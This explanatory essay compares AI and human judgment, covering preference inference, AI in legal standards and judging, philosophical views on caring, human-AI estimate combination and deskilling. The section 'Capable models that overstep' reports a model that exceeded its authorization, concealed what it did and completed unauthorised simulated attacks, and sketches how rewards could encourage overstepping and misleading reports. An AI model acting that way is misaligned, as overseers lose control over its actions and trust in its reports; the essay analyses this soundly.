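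What becomes of a university's graduates is a matter of prediction, though the university may have to wait thirty years for feedback. The $10 that the bank loses by refusing an honest customer is a prediction too. If 2 percent of those customers close their accounts, and each would have brought in $500 of profit, the average loss per refusal is 0.02 × $500 = $10. The bank can settle the matter from its records because it wants only profit. The university also has to decide how much an ethical graduate matters compared with a rich donor, and data on graduates' careers can't settle that.

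### Inferring values from choices

The university's past decisions might reveal how it makes that trade-off. AI researchers use a method called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's choices and looks for the values that best explain them. The program can assume that people always choose the best option or, more realistically, that they choose better options more often. In a common version, someone choosing between options worth *A* and *B* picks the first with probability:

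*e*^*A*/(*e*^*A* + *e*^*B*)

If the university prefers a dedicated volunteer to a donor's child in 73 of 100 similar cases, the program calculates that the university values the volunteer about 1 unit more, because a 1-unit difference corresponds to a preference rate of *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.73.

This formula treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a program that knows exactly how a person would behave in every situation. It still has to divide the explanation between what the person wants and how they turn their wants into actions. Take a woman who eats well and exercises but buys cigarettes every day. All of these explanations can fit her behavior perfectly:

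| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be healthy | Sensibly, except when her addiction defeats her |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever she wants |
| To ruin her health | Backwards, for example by exercising, except when she buys cigarettes |

Watching her for longer won't help, because the explanations all predict the same behaviour. But a machine trying to help her would act very differently depending on which explanation it accepted. It might hide her cigarettes, order more or try to make her ill. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without further assumptions the potential damage is severe. Whatever the machine does for her, there is some set of wants for which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

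When too many explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't help here. The explanation that she wants nothing and acts from habit needs little more than a description of her behavior, which every explanation has to include in some form. The backwards explanation is about as short as the sensible one, since it reverses both parts. The sensible one also has to specify how strong her addiction is and when she gives in to it, so it is probably longer than the absurd ones. They prove most of this for any reasonable programming language, but they argue for the last claim without proving it.

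People face the same problem, yet they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which can't be learned from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people who say they regret a purchase usually mean it.

This is a better argument for an ingredient beyond experience than anything in the economic model. Someone who watched a million people's choices without any such assumption could never work out what they wanted. But engineers can build assumptions into a machine, just as they give a neural network its starting structure. A language model can also learn from what people write about their regrets and their friends' mistakes, as long as it treats this writing as evidence of what people want. Choosing the assumptions may be harder. Armstrong and Mindermann note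 that ideas of rationality vary between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### Options that are hard to compare

A program that infers values from choices assumes that there are values to find. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. Suppose the musician is choosing between music and law, and after long thought she can't say that either is better. If they were equally good, an extra $500 a year in law should make law better. But she may well be just as torn, which suggests that they weren't equal.

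Another possible explanation is that one career is better and she doesn't know which. Someone who can't tell which of two parcels is heavier will usually still be unsure after putting a coin in one of them. Chang replies that people can have the same difficulty when they seem to have all the information they need, as when deciding whether a cup of coffee or a cup of tea tastes better to them. This reply seems stronger for drinks than for careers, since nobody choosing a career has already experienced all of it.

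In later work, Chang argues that someone facing such a choice can commit to one option and so give themselves a reason for it that they didn't have before. By committing to music, the musician makes herself someone for whom music matters more, and so settles which career is better for her. A machine might correctly predict that she will choose music, but it can't have known which career was better for her, because there was no fact about that before she chose. If the machine enrolled her in a music school based on its prediction, she wouldn't have made the commitment.

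The same could be true of Effron's client, which had to choose between selling a business that fitted its mission and selling one that was growing faster. If the two plans were on a par, neither Effron nor the AI-assisted analysis was mistaken, and the company's choice partly decided how much its mission mattered. That would give the company a reason to make the choice itself, but it wouldn't show that Effron had seen something the analysis missed.

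### Whose values count

In an essay for IVY, Bruce Schneier expects machines to take over questions of fact, such as whether a tumor is cancerous, while people keep questions of value, such as what immigration policy a country should have. But a question of value can be about what someone's values are or about whose values should count, and the role machines can play in answering it is very different in each case.

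What someone values is largely a fact about them, at least outside the kind of choice Chang describes. When patients are too ill to speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other stand-ins predicted this correctly about 68 percent of the time. A machine could plausibly identify the patient's values more accurately than the family. But the patient's wishes would matter because it is the patient's life, and the machine's accuracy wouldn't give its own preferences any weight.

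Schneier's example of music and quiet involves both kinds of question. Suppose a neighbor gains 5 from an hour's trumpet practice and three others lose 2 each. Under a rule that adds these up, the total is −1 and the practice should stop. A rule that favors whoever has the most at stake would let it go on. A machine could measure everyone's gains and losses exactly and apply either rule, but the measurements don't determine which rule to use. People disagree about how to combine their values, but one reader of Schneier's essay may be right that once a society decides how to do it, there is probably a best answer, which AI might find more easily than people.

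A machine could survey people about that too. But then somebody has to decide whose answers count and how to combine them, which starts a regress much like Kant's. In practice, people stop the regress by accepting a procedure, such as a vote. A machine might predict the vote very accurately, but people hold elections even when the polls leave little doubt about who will win.

### AI and legal standards

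Anyone applying a standard such as reasonable care has to decide how much safety is worth, so such standards are a useful test of whether a machine's values match people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 language models with 500 people on 25 questions about amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. The researchers asked each model for the reasonable amount 20 times.

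Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly tracked human judgments. The models' answers usually fell within the range of what people said, but the distributions differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions. Some of the typical answers were far apart:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation | 10 | 90 |
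| Weeks a defendant can wait for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Percentage of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features | 15 | 5 |
| Minutes a traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |

Patel and colleagues think the models may favor governments and corporations. That is possible, but some of the models' answers match figures in American law. Federal law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and California presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord, which is what nearly all the models answered. The models may have been reproducing legal rules, while ordinary people were expressing their values. This doesn't explain the models' answers about the carmaker's spending, where no such rule is likely to exist.

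The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Some of the variation among people may be noise, which would be good to remove from court decisions. But some of it probably reflects real disagreement about how much safety or privacy is worth. Twelve copies of one model would mostly agree from the start, so they would have less of that disagreement to discuss than a jury of twelve people might. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of older, white, male and more educated people.

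In the test, models from 2024 and 2025 had to give a number without any reasoning and with almost no facts. So the test measured their sense of what amounts are normal, but not how they would weigh the details of a particular wet-floor case.

Some judges already consult AI about what words mean. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, as law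 students had done, while the federal judges were swayed by sympathy.

Posner and Saran count this in the judges' favor. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their view that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength", because judges can depart from rules that would lead to bad outcomes. They also argue that GPT-4o must be worse than the judges because it decided like a student. This assumes the judges were right to respond to sympathy, which is the point in dispute. According to a Washington Post article quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, such results could reflect the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom.

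The experiment can't show which, because it had no independent measure of a good decision. It was also small, with only about eight judges for each version of the case. Whether a defendant's character should affect an appeal is a question about what the law should value. If a legislature decided that character should count, engineers could try to train a model to consider it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges on other grounds. He argues that even if an AI system could accurately predict how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection would apply even to a machine whose verdicts always matched those of the best judges, so researchers can't answer it with experiments that only compare verdicts.

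## Whether judgment requires having something at stake

Like Ebrahimi Afrouzi, several writers think an AI judge could reach all the right verdicts and still lack something. They think judgment is a commitment as well as a skill. In their view, a person who judges cares about getting the case right and has something to lose by getting it wrong, while a machine only produces an answer.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum defended an early version of this view in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was alarmed that people quickly confided in the program and credited it with understanding them.

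According to Just Tech's short summary of Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, a computation that can be programmed, from choosing, the product of judgment, which can take account of things like emotion. In a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that people ought not to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knows how to make computers wise.

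John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, couldn't see what would be wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms the patient in other ways. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. This is a reasonable worry, but it is a worry that the machine's overall results would be worse than a human therapist's. Researchers could look for the harm by asking patients of machine and human therapists how they see themselves. If they found none, Weizenbaum would be left with his claim that the machine decides on an unacceptable basis, and he would need to explain what an acceptable one is.

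He doesn't quite do this. In the same reply he says he can see no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but that it would learn about the world differently from a human being and so remain "alien" to some human affairs. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, says he was also influenced by the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who said that certain policy makers "did not judge; they calculated". Those policy makers were people, so being human evidently doesn't guarantee judgment. Arendt also complained of their irrational confidence that reality was calculable, but a better calculation that allowed more for error might have avoided that confidence. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, a mostly admiring review, objects that Weizenbaum explains what is wrong with calculation without giving an account of judgment to replace it.

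### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith tried to supply that account in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). Smith calls picking out objects and properties in the world "registering" it, as a shop assistant does when seeing water on the floor as a spill. Reckoning is manipulating representations, such as words or numbers, without understanding what they are about. A system defers to the world if it treats the world as the authority whenever its representation does not match. Judgment, he argues, requires registering a situation in a way that suits the circumstances, deferring to the world, and caring about the result. He describes this caring with a phrase from the philosopher John Haugeland, saying that the system must "give a damn".

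In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he says that if his cup of coffee seemed to leap two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that there had been an earthquake. If none of these explanations worked, he might have to change the categories he was using to describe the situation. He also points out that no list of instructions can cover everything. A child left in charge might protest, "But I did everything you said!" after letting something terrible happen, so parents leave their children with adults.

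The argument can be put in six steps:

1. Any description of a situation may leave out or misdescribe something important.
2. So a good judge must be able to notice when its description, or the categories it uses, doesn't fit the world.
3. To do this, it must treat the world rather than the description as the authority.
4. It will do that only if it cares about being right, and it can care only if it has something to lose.
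5. Current AI systems manipulate descriptions and care about nothing.
6. So they reckon and do not judge.

Smith doesn't claim that only humans could ever have judgment, but he thinks no current approach to AI will produce it.

The first three steps are persuasive. The typhoid physician's mistake was in how he described what he was doing on the ward, so he needed to question that description.

The fourth step is much weaker. Simple inference is enough to reject the idea that the cup leapt by itself. Suppose a cup does that once in a trillion times, while a blink or a jostled desk makes it seem to leap once in ten thousand. The ordinary explanation is then 100 million times more likely, and a program with those numbers would reach Smith's conclusion with nothing at stake. Questioning the categories is harder, but engineers can try to build systems that detect when their categories no longer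 fit. One of the AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed at a problem of this kind, but that doesn't show that solving it requires feelings.

Having something to lose can also make judgment worse. The judges facing re-election, for example, became more willing to detain people without any clear benefit to the public. For a similar reason, courts bar judges from cases in which they have money at stake. Smith could reply that he means a stake in the truth, not in one side winning. But then the benefit comes from caring about the truth, and he would need to show that only something vulnerable can care about it.

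Smith's example of a USB stick shows how hard it is to specify the missing ability. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in the drive, and a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer obeys. The file goes to the wrong stick because the computer can't distinguish a particular stick from "whatever is in the drive". A program could check the stick's serial number, but the trickster could fake that too, and a perfect copy might also fool a person. Once told about the swap, a person would understand that the file was on the wrong stick, and a current language model could work that out too. Smith would presumably call this more reckoning, but then it is unclear what the model would have to do differently. Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a sympathetic blog post, reports a similar difficulty in telling whether Smith is describing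 a specific mechanism or leaving a gap for a future theory.

### A point of view of one's own

The law professor Joshua Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, assumes that AI will eventually outdo people on every question of fact, including how a court will rule. He suggests that humans may still have a permanent role in law, for three reasons:

1. Judges and lawyers have to make moral judgments.
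2. Making a moral judgment requires a first-person point of view, which means being someone who has experiences and makes choices.
3. AI may be incapable of having one.

Legal philosophers disagree about whether morality is part of the law, but both sides accept that judges sometimes rely on it, for example when deciding whether a contract is unconscionable.

For the second, Davis points out that scientific instruments don't detect values, so someone has to hold them. Engineers can give a machine moral principles, examples of right and wrong decisions, or both, with rules for reconciling them. In each case people have supplied the morality. The machine might then apply it to new cases, but Davis expects people would have to keep intervening. New circumstances may call for moral distinctions nobody has drawn, people's values may change, and some of the original examples will have been mistakes.

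But people also get most of their moral views from others, and they can apply them to new cases. A judge who has never been in jail can decide how long it is reasonable to detain someone, partly by listening to people who have. She has suffered in other ways, which may help her understand them, but nobody knows how much of that understanding a machine could get from what people have written about jail. Davis accepts that AI should be able to handle a new case if past decisions contain the relevant distinctions. His argument therefore depends on how often past decisions lack them, which researchers could investigate by giving models new moral problems.

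Davis supports the third point by arguing that science hasn't explained consciousness, free will or the sense of being a single self, and that AI seems to be entirely a product of science. But brains evidently produce a point of view, and science hasn't explained how they do that either. His argument is therefore a reason to be unsure whether a machine could have a point of view, not a reason to think it couldn't. Davis presents his essay as the beginnings of an argument and says that nobody knows what conditions a computer would have to meet to have experiences.

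Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) are much more definite in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgment into seven stages and contrast each with what a language model does. At the last stage, a person makes a judgment that reflects their values and reputation, knowing they could lose a friendship or a job if they are wrong. A language model instead estimates which words are likely to come next. Companies train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this only makes a model behave as if it had preferences. They say the difference remains even when a model's answers are accurate.

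Their most striking example comes from earlier research on models trained this way. The models said that a woman should not be harassed to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted that a woman could be tortured to prevent one. Someone who cared about women being harmed would be unlikely to find torture more acceptable than harassment. The example suggests that a model without real values will eventually reveal this by giving a bad answer, but it is not evidence that anything is wrong when the answers are good.

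They also go too far in claiming that language models can't monitor their own uncertainty and can never withhold judgment. A model does have to produce words, but those words can be "I don't know". AI systems also couldn't have scored about as well as superforecasters if their stated probabilities had little to do with how often they were right. And describing a model as predicting the next word may be true but incomplete, just as it would be incomplete to describe a judge weighing the evidence only by saying that her neurons are firing.

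### Two deciders who always choose alike

Suppose two babysitters would make the same choices in every possible situation, one because she loves the child and the other because she wants to be paid. The parents might prefer the first, since children benefit from being loved, and a patient might want a caring doctor for a similar reason. But the second babysitter's decisions are just as good. If commitment makes no difference to any decision, it is hard to see why good judgment would require it.

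The best answer is that nobody can observe every possible situation. The parents see only a few evenings. A babysitter who only wants to be paid will look after the child well as long as the parents can find out what she did. In a situation they didn't foresee and would never hear about, she has no reason to do more than they told her to, whereas a babysitter who loves the child does. On this account, commitment is valuable because it gives people a reason to expect good decisions when nobody is checking.

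Testing can't fully replace that reason. Suppose a company gives an AI system 1,000 tasks and it never does anything it shouldn't. If the system misbehaves in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that it passes all 1,000 is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.003. So the company can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million tasks. This calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble the tests. The company would have learned little about how the system handles unfamiliar tasks, or what it does when it can tell that nobody is testing it.

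This is a good argument for wanting a decider that behaves well without supervision, but it doesn't show that the decider must feel anything. A reliable tendency to protect the child in unfamiliar situations would be enough. Smith might say that only something that cares could have such a tendency, but that is a prediction that a machine could disprove. Caring isn't enough for good judgment either. For years many loving parents put their babies to sleep face down, as doctors had advised, without knowing that it increased the risk of sudden death.

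It is also harder to tell whether a machine is committed. The parents can learn something when the babysitter gives up an evening with her friends because the child is ill, and they know roughly what makes other people do such things. Kind words from a chatbot are weaker evidence, because its developers trained it on human writing and then rewarded the answers that people liked.

### Capable models that overstep

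Recent AI models give some idea of how skill can exist without restraint. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model tended to exceed its authorization without checking back and didn't always disclose what it had done. Closely related models had scored near the top of reasoning benchmarks, so a general inability to reason probably doesn't explain this behavior.

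It is hard to say how serious the problem was. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not identify those evaluations.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a closely related model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulations. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this increase could come from greater skill, since a weaker model might attempt as many attacks and complete fewer. The tests also left out OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently if it detected that the targets were simulated.

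The model's reasoning is more informative than the totals. In some runs it concluded that an action was outside the permitted scope and went ahead anyway, for instance on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In those runs the model could apply the rule to the case, which is all Kant's definition of judgment requires, but it didn't act on the answer. This looks like the separation Weizenbaum and Smith would expect, in which a system reasons well but isn't committed to the limits people set for it. However, a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached its decision. And if it judged the action harmless because the targets were simulated, it was right about the harm, and its only mistake was to treat that as permission.

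A simpler explanation is that training rewarded the wrong thing. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

Some invented numbers show how training could produce this result. Suppose a model gets 1 point for finishing a task and 0 for stopping to ask permission, but loses 5 points instead if graders notice that it overstepped. If they notice 10 percent of the time, overstepping earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points on average, so training encourages it. If they notice 20 percent of the time, it earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 points, so training discourages it. But if a misleading report lowered the rate to 10 percent again,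 training would encourage the model to overstep and write one. This would explain both problems OpenAI found, but OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause, so it is only a plausible guess.

People respond similarly to bad incentives. In 2016 American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened large numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The employees presumably understood what permission was. They also had a lot at stake, because they could lose their jobs for missing targets, and this was part of why they broke the rules. Others with the same targets refused to open fake accounts. The difference illustrates what commitment adds, but it came from what the employees cared about, since both groups had something to lose.

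The comparison is imperfect because the employees already had values when the bank set their targets, whereas training shapes a model's dispositions from the start. A model's lack of commitment may therefore be a result of bad rewards rather than a separate problem. If so, the incidents are evidence about how companies have trained these models, but only weak evidence that no machine could be committed to anything.

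OpenAI could learn more by rewarding a model for stopping at the limits of its authority, then testing it on kinds of tasks not included in its training. A model that stopped only on familiar tasks would be like the child who did everything the parents said. If a model also stopped on unfamiliar tasks, even when overstepping would have been useful and nobody seemed to be watching, it would have the reliability that makes commitment valuable in a person, whether or not it felt anything.

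## What a person adds to a more accurate machine

Even if a machine stays within its authority and makes more accurate estimates than the people it works with, those people can improve its estimates as long as their mistakes are different enough from the machine's.

Imagine that a machine and an experienced banker each estimate the lowest price a seller would accept. Both are right on average, but the machine's errors have a standard deviation of 1 million and the banker's have a standard deviation of 2 million. Call these spreads *m* and *h*, and let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of errors. If the banker's estimate gets a weight of *w* and the machine's gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error (the square of its standard deviation) is:

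*w*²*h*² + (1 − *w*)²*m*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ*hm*

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

*w* = (*m*² − ρ*hm*)/(*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*)

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two estimates, so it is positive. The banker's estimate therefore deserves a positive weight only if the numerator is positive, which means that ρ must be less than *m*/*h*, or 0.5 here. If the correlation is 0.2, her weight is 0.6/4.2, or about 14 percent, and the error variance falls from 1 to about 0.91. When the machine's estimate is 80 million and hers is 83.5 million, the best combined estimate is 80.5 million.

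| Correlation of errors | Banker's best weight | Variance of the combined error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 24% | 0.66 |
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1 |

The banker's estimate helps only if it gets roughly the right weight. At a correlation of 0.2, a plain average of the two estimates has a variance of 1.45, much higher than the machine's alone, and giving hers a weight above about 29 percent makes the combined estimate less accurate than the machine's. This may be why Gemini's Kickstarter predictions got worse when researchers combined them with the best investor's.

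### Different information

Suppose the banker copies the machine's estimate and adds random errors until her spread is 2. The correlation between her errors and the machine's is exactly 0.5, the threshold, and her estimate should get no weight. If the correlation is below 0.5, her estimate contains something useful that the machine's doesn't. She may have heard about a feud or learned from deals that aren't in the machine's records.

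The formula doesn't depend on her being human. A second program with a spread of 2 and a correlation of 0.2 would also get 14 percent of the weight. So when a person improves a machine's estimate, this shows that she has different information or uses it differently, but it isn't evidence that she has a different faculty.

A company can check whether an expert's estimates add anything to a machine's by recording both before the outcome is known. If the outcome tends to be higher than the machine's estimate when the expert's estimate is also higher, the expert deserves some weight, even if she is usually less accurate than the machine.

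Averaging is still a crude way to use what she knows, because it gives her estimate the same weight in every deal. In most deals she may have no information that the machine lacks, and her estimate should then get no weight, but it may deserve far more than 14 percent in the deal where she knows about the feud. If the machine can use that fact sensibly, it would usually be better to add it to the machine's inputs and get a new estimate.

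### Experiments with people and AI together

In the early 2020s, people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found an average shortfall of 0.23 in Hedges' *g*, a measure much like the *d* in the research on clinicians. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.64.

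The average hides a large difference. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team of researchers who used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
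| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The participants who judged hotel reviews may have scored below the AI because they overruled it without knowing when it was wrong. If a person and the AI made mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 48 of every 100 reviews, and the AI would be right on about 33 of those and the person on about 15. A person who always accepted the AI's answer would score 73 percent. Keeping her own answer in a random 22 percent of the disagreements would lower that to 69 percent, which is what the participants scored. Always knowing which of the two was right would raise it to 88 percent, but that was never realistic, because people who are right 55 percent of the time are often right by luck and can't tell when.

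Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That fits the results, but they didn't test it. In more than 95 percent of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those, people and AI together did somewhat better than either alone, by 0.22, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance. Combining people and AI also seemed to help when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain wasn't statistically significant either.

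These results come from AI systems that are now outdated. But AI has since become more accurate than people at many more tasks, and combinations of people and AI did badly when the AI was more accurate than the people.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who knows how accurate she is but not how accurate the AI is. She wants a rule for using its predictions that is certain to do better, on average, than ignoring them. They prove that such a rule exists if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors aren't positively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, she can be certain of a benefit only if the AI is accurate enough, or she is inaccurate enough, to make up for the correlation.

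This is the reverse of the banker's problem: whether the machine helps the person. Byun and Wilder then found a correlation of only 0.216 between people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models when both predicted the results of 43 social science experiments. The people were more accurate, but a cautious combination of the two still reduced the remaining error by about 3 percent. When the researchers told the AI to reason as a contrarian, its own predictions got worse, but its mistakes differed more from people's. The correlation fell to −0.338, and the combination reduced the error by about 6 percent.

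On ForecastBench, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963. By the banker's formula, assuming unbiased errors, the correlation would have had to be below about 0.94 for the human forecasts to deserve any weight. But the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, while always answering 50 percent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.25. Either those forecasts were remarkably bad or Byun and Wilder used an unusual scale, so the result may not apply to good forecasters. Asking the AI to think differently sometimes lowered the correlation, but made it negative in only one of the 12 combinations of instructions and tasks they tried.

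### Deferring too much and overriding badly

A person who could improve on a machine's answer may accept it anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

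Real systems make far fewer mistakes than this, so a radiologist is usually right to trust one. But the experiment shows that she may not notice when the system is wrong, which is when a hospital would most want her opinion. Her trust can also do harm when the system misses something. In a small study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined cases in which the AI had missed a cancer. Their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it.

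Physicians defer to human experts too. Sánchez reports another experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Training didn't prevent deference either. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately mistaken advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

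People can also fail by rejecting good advice, as most of the bail judges and hiring managers in the override studies seem to have done. In a trial with OpenAI's GPT-4, which Sánchez also describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median reasoning score of 76 percent and those without it had 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions or asked it poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

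Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the machine's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference, on average, to how well they did. It seems more promising to have the expert write down her own answer before she sees the machine's. Once she has seen it, nobody can tell how much of her answer is independent, and a wrong suggestion may have drawn her towards the same mistake. Answering first takes more of her time, and somebody still has to decide what to do when the two answers disagree.

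Hospitals can also choose which cases people look at most closely. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, an AI system's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two examined each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with this system, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists examined every mammogram without AI, and that their reading workload was 44 percent lower. The trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it could not measure how much the radiologists added to the AI.

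### Formal and real authority

A person who reviews a machine's recommendations also has limited attention. Agrawal and colleagues include this limit in their 2018 model of prediction and judgment. They use the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, if a manager signs whatever her deputy recommends, the deputy has real authority.

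In the model, the person has formal authority over many kinds of decision. For each kind, she can either monitor the machine's recommendations for hidden costs or let the recommendations take effect unchecked. The more kinds she monitors, the less likely she is to spot a hidden cost in any of them.

As an invented example, suppose a company would lose $100,000, $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 a month to hidden costs in four kinds of decision if nobody caught them. If the manager monitors only one kind, she prevents 90 percent of the loss in it. If she monitors two, she prevents 80 percent of the loss in each, and the share falls to 70 percent for three and 60 percent for four.

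| Kinds monitored | Share of loss prevented | Total saved, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 90% | 90 |
| The first two | 80% | 120 |
| The first three | 70% | 119 |
| All four | 60% | 108 |

She does best by monitoring only the first two kinds of decision. If she added the third, she would prevent $14,000 of loss there but lose $15,000 by paying less attention to the first two. So the machine gets real authority over the third and fourth kinds, although she would improve those decisions if she monitored them. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in general, the person monitors the decisions where judgment matters most and leaves the rest to the machine, including some where her input would help.

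They also prove that if the decisions where judgment matters most become more common, the person should monitor fewer kinds of decision and leave more kinds to the machine. For example, if the first kind became five times as common, its hidden costs would rise to 500 thousand dollars. The manager would then save 450 thousand by monitoring only that kind and 440 thousand by monitoring the first two.

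The manager is using her attention as well as she can, but her signature on a decision doesn't show that she thought about it. A company that wants her judgment on the third kind has to hire another reviewer or reduce her other work, because adding a box for her to sign won't produce that judgment.

The model leaves out how a radiologist's judgment changes over time. If she checks 50 scans a day and the machine makes one serious mistake in every 1,000, she will encounter about one mistake every four weeks. If she misses it, she may not find out for years, so she gets little of the quick, clear feedback that people learn from.

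### When the practice disappears

If people acquire judgment through practice, a company that automates the practice also removes the source of the judgment. In the first example, the banker got 14 percent of the weight in the combined estimate. If lack of practice doubled the spread of her errors from 2 to 4, while the correlation stayed at 0.2, her weight would fall to about 1 percent. It would fall by the same amount if her spread stayed at 2 but the machine's fell by half.

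A company may not notice the problem for a long time. Suppose a bank has 20 senior advisers who each serve for 20 years, so one retires each year. New recruits spend ten years checking figures and drafting documents, and one in three eventually becomes a senior adviser, so the bank hires three a year. It then gives the junior work to AI and stops hiring. For the next ten years it can still promote people it has already hired, and its wage bill falls as each group of juniors moves on without being replaced. After that it has nobody to promote when a senior adviser retires, and ten years later half of them are gone.

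The bank could instead hire senior advisers from its competitors. But every bank can reason this way, and each has little reason to pay for training that may benefit a rival, so there may be too few advisers for all of them. Whether a shortage matters depends on how much the advisers still add. If they add only the small improvement in the first example, the bank might reasonably decide that ten years of training isn't worth it.

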